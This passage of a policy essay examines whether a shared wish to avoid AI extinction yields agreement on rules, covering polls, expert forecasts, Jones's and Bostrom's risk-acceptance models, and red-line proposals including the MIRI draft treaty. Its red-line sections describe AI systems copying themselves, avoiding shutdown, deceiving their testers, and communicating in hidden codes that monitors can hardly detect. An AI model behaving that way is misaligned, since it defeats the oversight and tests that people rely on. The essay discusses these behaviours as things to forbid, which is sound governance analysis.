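Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey can't show whether the change lasted a week. But if an hour can change newcomers' estimates this much, many of the opinions pollsters record from the general public are probably unsettled, and a good speaker on the other side might change them back.

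The answers from before the talk also show that people with different estimates of the danger can agree with the 2023 sentence. Of the respondents, 93% agreed with it, but 43% put the danger below 40% and the rest put it higher. Agreement was lower in other groups, at 70% of 1,001 US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

### Support for a specific rule

Many Americans support rules on AI without putting extinction first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Because the question included this drawback, the result shows more than a general wish for safety. Far fewer supported the strictest option, with 30% wanting to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% preferring to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI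 harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to testing the control part of the survival standard. The institute, an advocacy group, reports that voters of both parties want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. Voters also chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered.

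In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI at least until it is safe and controllable, including the 30% of respondents who thought nobody should ever build it. All of them could vote for the same prohibition today, but only the 30% would want to keep it once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. But 16% in the same survey thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Some respondents also supported policies that are hard to combine. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

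Trippenbach and colleagues propose building this looser kind of support deliberately, by campaigning on jobs and children and then using the resulting pressure to win safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These measures would also help protect against catastrophes. People could therefore end up with a rule that protects survival without first sharing survival as a goal, so step 2 might matter less than the argument supposes. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could also achieve only age limits for chatbots.

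Any of these rules would need someone to administer it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rushing to stay ahead of countries like China. There was little agreement, however, on who should regulate AI. In the Associated Press poll, 39% trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI well. The Future of Life Institute's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, but a government that expects to lead the race may be reluctant to let them decide.

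## Agreeing on the goal while disagreeing about acceptable risk

Anyone deciding whether to build superhuman AI will have to decide how much risk of extinction is too much, and promising to avoid extinction doesn't settle that. A government could sincerely want humanity to survive and still accept a 5% chance that an AI project would cause extinction if it expected the project to cure most diseases, while another government with the same goal could refuse even a one-in-a-million chance.

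Two parties who both want to avoid catastrophe might disagree about how likely it is. Or they might agree on the odds and disagree about acceptable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in return for the expected benefits. New evidence can, at least in principle, bring estimates of the odds closer together. Acceptable risk depends much more on people's values, such as how much they want to be richer or live longer, and whether they care about people who haven't been born. Either disagreement is enough to make step 3 of the argument fail, the move from a shared goal to a shared view of which risks to refuse.

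### How likely a catastrophe is

Many people first heard AI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, and Elon Musk up to 20%. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

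These figures estimate different things. Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive, and surveys of experts have the same problem. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. But a million deaths, or $100 billion in damage, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

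People can use the same definition, argue for weeks, and still disagree sharply. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

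At the start, the median estimate of the risk was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

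The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents.

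The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within that time. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. They would therefore disagree about how urgently a treaty to keep humans in control is needed.

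Past accuracy doesn't settle whether superforecasters or subject experts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, all of which had known answers by mid-2025.

More recent forecasts suggest that the risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly to 2030, and at 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe on this scale could still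 leave billions of survivors. This part of the disagreement should shrink as governments see how fast AI progresses, but they may find out too late to negotiate.

### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much risk people should accept if they all agree on the odds. He supposes that advanced AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it would carry some chance of killing everyone. In his model, a society can use the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the higher living standards for good.

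To compare the gain with the danger, Jones puts a dollar value on a year of life. American estimates are about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. At an annual risk of 1%, using the AI for another year therefore costs people 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, for every year they might have lived. The gain is 10%, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, an additional dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the cost reaches 10% and they should stop.

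In symbols, let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing a person gets from consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) the wellbeing added by one more unit of it. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*).

If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the annual risk of extinction, the best time to stop is when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of additional wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises very slowly. For it to go from six to ten, consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. A 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to a one-in-three chance over those 40 years, and by this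 reckoning people should accept it.

When *γ* is 2, the benefit of additional wealth falls much faster. The value of a year of life reaches ten after consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes about four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

But if the annual risk is 2%, the loss from another year of AI is 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so both kinds of people should refuse to start. In the table, the rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the other two apply his formula to different risks.

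| Annual risk of extinction | Years of use, *γ* = 1 | Total risk accepted, *γ* = 1 | Years of use, *γ* = 2 | Total risk accepted, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

People with very different attitudes to wealth can agree completely if they think AI is dangerous enough. Below an annual risk of about 1.7% they disagree, and their disagreement grows as the risk they estimate falls. Small changes in that estimate also matter a lot. Someone with logarithmic utility who raised their estimate of the annual risk from 1% to 1.5% would cut the total risk they accepted from 33% to 10%.

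Jones also considers the most favourable case for AI, in which it delivers infinite consumption immediately. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain death would be worth taking, a result Jones finds unappealing. With *γ* at 2, consumption can provide only so much wellbeing, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%.

Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra income does more for them and so a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to them. With *γ* at 2, an American with average consumption should refuse to start if the annual risk is above 1.7%. By the same formula, somebody who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and somebody who consumes twice as much should accept only 0.8%. This assumes that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. A poor country that expected the profits to go abroad would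 have much less reason to accept the risk.

The people building AI may not share the public's attitude to risk either. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says risk-tolerant entrepreneurs may be more willing than the average person to take these gambles.

None of these percentages is a recommendation. Jones says the annual risks of 1% and 2% are made up, and the model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either gives each person a one-in-ten chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would make them more cautious. Parfit would have been more cautious too, because he thought killing the last survivors would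 be far worse than killing everyone before them.

### Longer lives

The limits rise steeply if AI can postpone death. In another version of the model, Jones replaces the annual danger with a one-time risk when people first switch the AI on. With *γ* at 2 and 10% growth, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. With *γ* at 3, the same change raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%.

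More consumption soon stops adding much to a good life, while another healthy year adds nearly as much as the one before. Jones (2025) argues in a set of slides that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have. Medical progress also lowers the risk of death, which AI threatens to raise. A person who cares only about staying alive doesn't mind whether cancer or AI kills them, and will accept more danger from AI if AI removes enough danger from disease.

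Jones finds that whether concern for future generations should make people more cautious depends on what AI does. If AI only makes people richer, then the less they discount the future, the less risk they should accept, and the limit eventually falls to zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, future generations benefit too. If the same number of people were born every year and AI would double their lifespans, a utilitarian who gave all generations equal weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, because a 50% chance of twice as many years of life gives the same expected total. Someone who sees humanity as an inheritance to pass on, as Ord suggests, has no reason to make this calculation.

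Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today should accept far higher risk. Stuart Russell and others have compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes.

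The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *L* be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *M* the number if it works. Launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − *L*/*M*.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

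These figures show only when a gamble raises average life expectancy, and a sensible person might still refuse it. By the same formula, a coin toss between doubling your remaining years and dying immediately is an even bet, but Bostrom writes that few people would accept it. Later versions of the model account for this reluctance and for people caring less about the distant future. Both changes make Bostrom's advice more cautious, but the general pattern remains.

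The choice is also usually about how long to wait. In one of Bostrom's models, safety research steadily lowers the chance of disaster while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of about nine years, until the risk is just under 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by about two percentage points, but some 2.5% of people would die of other causes in that year. From then on, delay would deprive at least as many people of long lives as it saved.

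Like Jones, Bostrom finds that how much risk people should accept depends on their circumstances. If AI added 20 years to everybody's life, someone with ten years left would break even at a risk of 67%, and someone with 60 years left at 25%. The old and the sick therefore have reason to want an earlier launch, and so do people whose lives are poor or miserable, since they have less to lose.

Bostrom attaches large caveats to his analysis. He considers only people who already exist, leaving the interests of future generations for later work, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If anything practical follows, he thinks it is to move quickly towards very capable AI and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, when safety researchers could study the actual system.

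Bostrom's models also count only deaths. He notes in the conclusion that people might tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction, possibly up to 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. Someone who reasons this way could take the ban on extinction seriously but see little point in the clause about control.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled, and in *Full speed ahead!* he accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. He argues that Bostrom can present calculations that favour speed and then, if anyone objects, say that they only show where one moral perspective leads. The charge seems a little harsh, since the subtitle of Bostrom's paper includes the restriction to existing people. It is a fairer complaint about the paper's likely influence, because a company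 that wants to move fast could easily quote the 97% and leave out the caveats.

Häggström's other objections matter more for an agreement between parties with different values. Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people would live, but people also want things for their grandchildren's grandchildren. Häggström suspects that the average person, offered a thousand years of life in return for accepting even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the question mad. Bostrom's paper also does not mention consent. A launch of superintelligence would affect everyone at once, so people could not individually refuse it as a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, but it seems reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes the gamble.

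### Safety standards and the price of prevention

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower still, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Those multiples imply an actual risk of about one in a thousand a year, much lower than Hubinger's estimate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the most frightening forecasts.

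Russell's strict limit on risk depends on leaving the benefits of AI out of the comparison, or at least not letting them raise the limit very much. A regulator can be strict about reactors partly because there are other ways to make electricity, but Bostrom treats superintelligence as the only likely cure for ageing within most people's lifetimes. Bostrom agrees that if ordinary medicine or narrower AI systems could slow ageing, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for a safer launch. Much of the disagreement between Russell and Bostrom is therefore about medicine and what less powerful AI can do for it.

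According to NDTV, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Leaving the decision to the companies would therefore not even reveal what their leaders consider acceptable, since an executive in that position may be running a risk that he thinks is far too high.

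An ordinary economic argument also supports reducing the risk, even for people who don't care about distant generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, it could justify spending 5–10% of income every year, if the money removed the risk.

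Jones assumes that half of the extinction risk cannot be reduced, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Even so, with a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the average is above 8%, and spending at least 1% is justified in most of them. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also use standard cost-benefit analysis to defend large spending on prevention, without giving any weight to future generations.

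This is a promising basis for agreement, since a finance ministry can accept the reasoning without taking a philosophical position. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement about odds. With its other assumptions unchanged, Jones's formula gives no reason to spend anything once the risk over the decade falls below about 0.24%. The median sceptic in the forecasting project put the risk over the whole rest of the century at half that. To persuade such a person, a supporter of spending would have to find cheaper ways to reduce the danger or appeal to the interests of future generations after all.

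The calculation also leaves open whether to build the technology. A government could spend 5% of GDP on safety and then launch a system it thought had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### What the public would accept

Häggström's guess about ordinary people has some support. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Respondents could demand a high standard without giving anything up, so this result alone doesn't show what they would sacrifice for it. Two other questions did include a trade-off.

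In one of them, half the respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. Under Bostrom's simple formula, the 20 extra years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%. In the other, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the risk fell steadily over those ten years, launching immediately would be better under Bostrom's undiscounted model, because more than a fifth of people would die of other causes during the wait. So most respondents seem to weigh the deaths that might occur during a delay very differently from Bostrom, or not to have thought of them.

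The respondents also disagreed with one another. If half of them refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, roughly half would presumably accept it, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. Australia is also a rich country, where Jones would expect people to be cautious, so the answers may be poor evidence of what people in India or Nigeria would accept. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025, so respondents answered before the alarm over Coxon's resignation.

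Noetel compares the public's demands with forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe between 2% and 12% by 2100. These numbers match the medians for superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes. The comparison with flying is rough, since the flying figure covers a single flight and the AI figure covers most of a century. Still, most people would probably reject even a 2% chance of everyone on Earth being killed in the next 75 years.

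### Refusing the same risk without the same number

Step 3 therefore doesn't follow from the earlier steps. People who sincerely share the goal of survival have named limits on acceptable risk ranging from one in a billion per year to about one in three, and their estimates of the actual risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A treaty that said only "avoid extinction" would let each party apply its own limit and its own estimate.

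A supporter can reply that two governments can refuse the same project without a common number, as long as each thinks the risk is higher than it would accept. Several sceptics in the forecasting project reasoned like this. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of them found their own estimates worryingly high, although the worried group's were far higher. One called the risk low at a glance but much too high given the stakes. Another thought that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were clearly intolerable.

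An example with three imaginary governments shows how far the reply holds. All three want humanity to survive, and each is deciding whether to allow a new AI system. The last column assumes that safety research then cuts each government's risk estimate to a tenth of its original value.

| Government | Chance of extinction it expects | Highest chance it accepts | Decision now | Decision after safety research |
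|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | Refuse | Allow |
| B | 1% | 0.01% | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | 0.1% | 4% | Allow | Allow |

A and B can sign a ban today even though they disagree about how great the risk is and how much of it to accept. If they wrote down only that the present risk was too high, A would want to lift the ban as soon as the research succeeded, and B would not. They could postpone that disagreement by agreeing on a procedure for lifting the ban, but they would still have to specify what counts as safe enough, or who decides.

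C accepts exactly as much risk as A but still won't sign, because it doesn't believe the danger is real. C already agrees that human survival matters, so evidence might persuade it better than appeals to that value. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics were mostly unmoved by theory but would revise their forecasts if real systems demonstrated dangerous capabilities. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and more worried forecasters was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Since C expects such tests to come out well, it could agree now to run them jointly and to stop if they came out badly. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, so C might see the results and still want to carry on.

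A short pause would require less of C than a ban. Even Bostrom, whose break-even figures are the highest, thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were about equally advanced and getting close to dangerous systems. Inspectors could perhaps check that both countries' biggest AI centres were idle. The two countries would need to agree that a few more months of safety work were worth the delay.

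## What a rule against extinction or loss of control has to contain

Two governments that agreed to suspend large training runs would still need a written rule. Without one, each would decide for itself which runs are large enough to count, whether military projects are included, and when the suspension ends. Step 4 of the argument is that the parties can turn a shared view of the danger into a binding rule that others can check. People who agree completely about the goal can still disagree about every choice involved in writing that rule.

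### The choices behind a red line

A rule that simply forbade causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control would be useless, even though almost everyone could sign it, because after a breach nobody would be in a position to enforce it. Drafters therefore have to forbid something that happens earlier. The table shows the options for one danger, an AI system that copies itself across the internet until nobody can recall it.

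| What the rule forbids | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | Letting copies of a system spread beyond recall | A breach comes to light too late |
| A use | Ordering a system to spread itself | Does nothing about a system that spreads unprompted |
| A behaviour | A system copying itself without permission | A system may behave well only during tests |
| A capability | A system being able to copy itself | Also rules out systems that never would |
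| An activity | Training a system with more than a set amount of computing power | Computing power is only a rough guide to danger |

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, stresses the difference between banning uses of AI and banning behaviours. A ban on a use restricts the people who deploy a system, though the system may still be able to do what is banned. Under a ban on a behaviour, designers must build the system so that it refuses even when a user orders it to comply or tries to trick it.

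The drafters then need a threshold. According to the essay, self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless job is also increasing what it can do. The essay's remedy is to describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrow the grey area between them.

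Someone also has to show whether a given system stays within the limit. The essay puts this burden on developers, but says that "probably they cannot" prove this for today's large language models. Who bears the burden of proof therefore largely decides the result. If developers must prove safety, the rule works as a ban until someone finds a better method, whereas developers can carry on if regulators must prove danger.

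A rule also has to specify who runs the tests, who may enter a data centre to check, what happens after a breach, and who can lift the ban. These provisions matter at least as much as the wording of the ban itself. For example, a ban on self-replication that each company checks for itself is very different from the same ban checked by foreign inspectors.

### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two research organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign to get governments to make these choices. It asks for an international agreement by the end of 2026 that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations supported it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson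 of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

The campaign gives examples of AI uses and behaviours that governments might forbid. The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, mass surveillance, and deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. The behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and self-replication without human authorisation. Another candidate, the "termination principle", would forbid developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost meaningful control of it. This principle comes closest to the control half of the survival standard.

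The campaign doesn't endorse any of these examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its supporters have therefore agreed that there should be red lines, but not on which ones. The list also covers much more than threats to survival. The campaign calls red lines the lowest common denominator among states, but a ban on mass surveillance would demand a lot of many governments. All of UNESCO's member states have adopted a recommendation against such surveillance, though adopting a recommendation commits them to little.

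Even the campaign's plan for 2026 was less ambitious than its text. Under that plan, the General Assembly might pass a resolution inviting treaty negotiations by the end of the year, or a group of willing states might open them. Either step would only begin work on a treaty.

With a few weeks left, governments still have no such agreement, although many have called for one. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pressed for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States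 would oppose a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The United States and China have made more progress on a lighter measure. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. But the September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

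On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If they took the full year, the framework would come almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline, and it would not have to contain any red lines.

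### Lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed

Scientists have got further than governments in naming particular lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. In Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a joint statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

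- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist;
- act to increase its power and influence "unduly";
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

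Four of the five lines depend on a word that the statement doesn't define. The other, on copying and improvement, leaves unclear how much human assistance is enough to satisfy it, for example when a company's managers approve a research project and AI systems do nearly all the work of designing the next model. The line on deception protects the tests, since a system that can fool its examiners could pass any of them.

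The statement relies mainly on national regulators. Governments would register the most advanced models and training runs within their borders, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice later in 2024, specifies that they should show this to their domestic authorities. The Venice participants also wanted agreements under which national safety authorities would prepare for emergencies together, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Leading Chinese and international scientists called for red lines again in July 2025, in a "Shanghai Consensus" described in aisafetychina's *Special Edition*.

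These statements are good evidence that prominent scientists in rival countries can agree on a list. They don't bind any government, and the scientists didn't have to decide what their own countries would give up.

### The Athens Roundtable's attempt to be more definite

In December 2025, 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries discussed unacceptable AI risks behind closed doors. They met at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the areas they identified, which range from biological weapons and loss of control to children's safety and the use of AI in criminal sentencing. The specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

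To prevent loss of control, participants suggested banning systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) in real time without human involvement. They also wanted to keep advanced systems away from large financial services and from the hardware the systems run on, and to ban them from communicating with each other in hidden codes. These rules are more specific than a rule against "power-seeking", but the ban on hidden codes would be hard to enforce because conventional monitoring can hardly detect them.

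Participants also saw how such lines might fail. A capable system could persuade a person to buy what it wasn't allowed to buy itself. AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. Governments might claim that superficial human oversight was enough for their own projects, arguing that everyone would benefit if they won the race against a rival.

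The participants broadly thought it more realistic to work through procurement rules, existing regulators and model laws that each country could adapt than to wait for an ambitious treaty. But many warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. They hoped to make progress at a series of meetings in 2026. Only one of these, the G20 summit in the United States on 14–15 December, is still to come.

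### A complete draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a fifteen-article agreement to show what a prohibition like the one in the 2025 open letter would involve in practice.

| Choice | The draft's answer |
|---|---|
| What the rule forbids | Developing superintelligence, and activities that materially advance towards it |
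| Threshold | No training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and none above 10<sup>22</sup> without approval |
| Who measures | A technical body that answers to a council of the United States and China |
| Who inspects | The technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence services |
| What follows a breach | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
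| Who can change it | The council, by consensus |

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, or confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting the number of calculations used in training. Their upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them extensively. Under the draft, anyone who broke the limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they were actually doing.

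Inspectors can enforce a limit on calculations only if they know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the upper threshold in under three hours. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

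All this assumes that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three more years at that rate, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days instead of two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, although Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing. Officials might interview people who used to work on forbidden topics and monitor what jobs they took next. Specialised research, for example on medical diagnosis, could continue.

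If one country suspected another of running a secret project, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Refusing would give the other country reason to be suspicious. Scher and colleagues also rely partly on the two countries' intelligence services to fill this gap, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by other countries.

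If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member with credible evidence that someone was breaking the rules to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. Countries that had never signed could also be targets. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, it presumably could not rule against an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's consent. A member leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

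The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for lifting the restrictions, but they suggest waiting for a years-long record of success in AI alignment research. They expect this might take decades. World leaders might also want to wait until they had dealt with mass unemployment or the concentration of power. In that case, the parties would have to settle some of their disagreements about a good society before ending the ban.

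Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. They focused on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing systems could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption may already be out of date. If current systems can speed it up substantially, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which would be more invasive.

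### Whether a thin goal needs thick means

A critic can accept that the goal of this draft requires little moral agreement and still object that the means require much more. The means redistribute power, secrecy, income and freedom of research, which people with different values fight over.

Two governments would control the rules for everyone. Other members could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without being a member. Companies would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above the lower threshold, and even intelligence agencies would have to accept some checks on their data centres. Chip makers might face limits on production, and a researcher could break the law by publishing a better training method.

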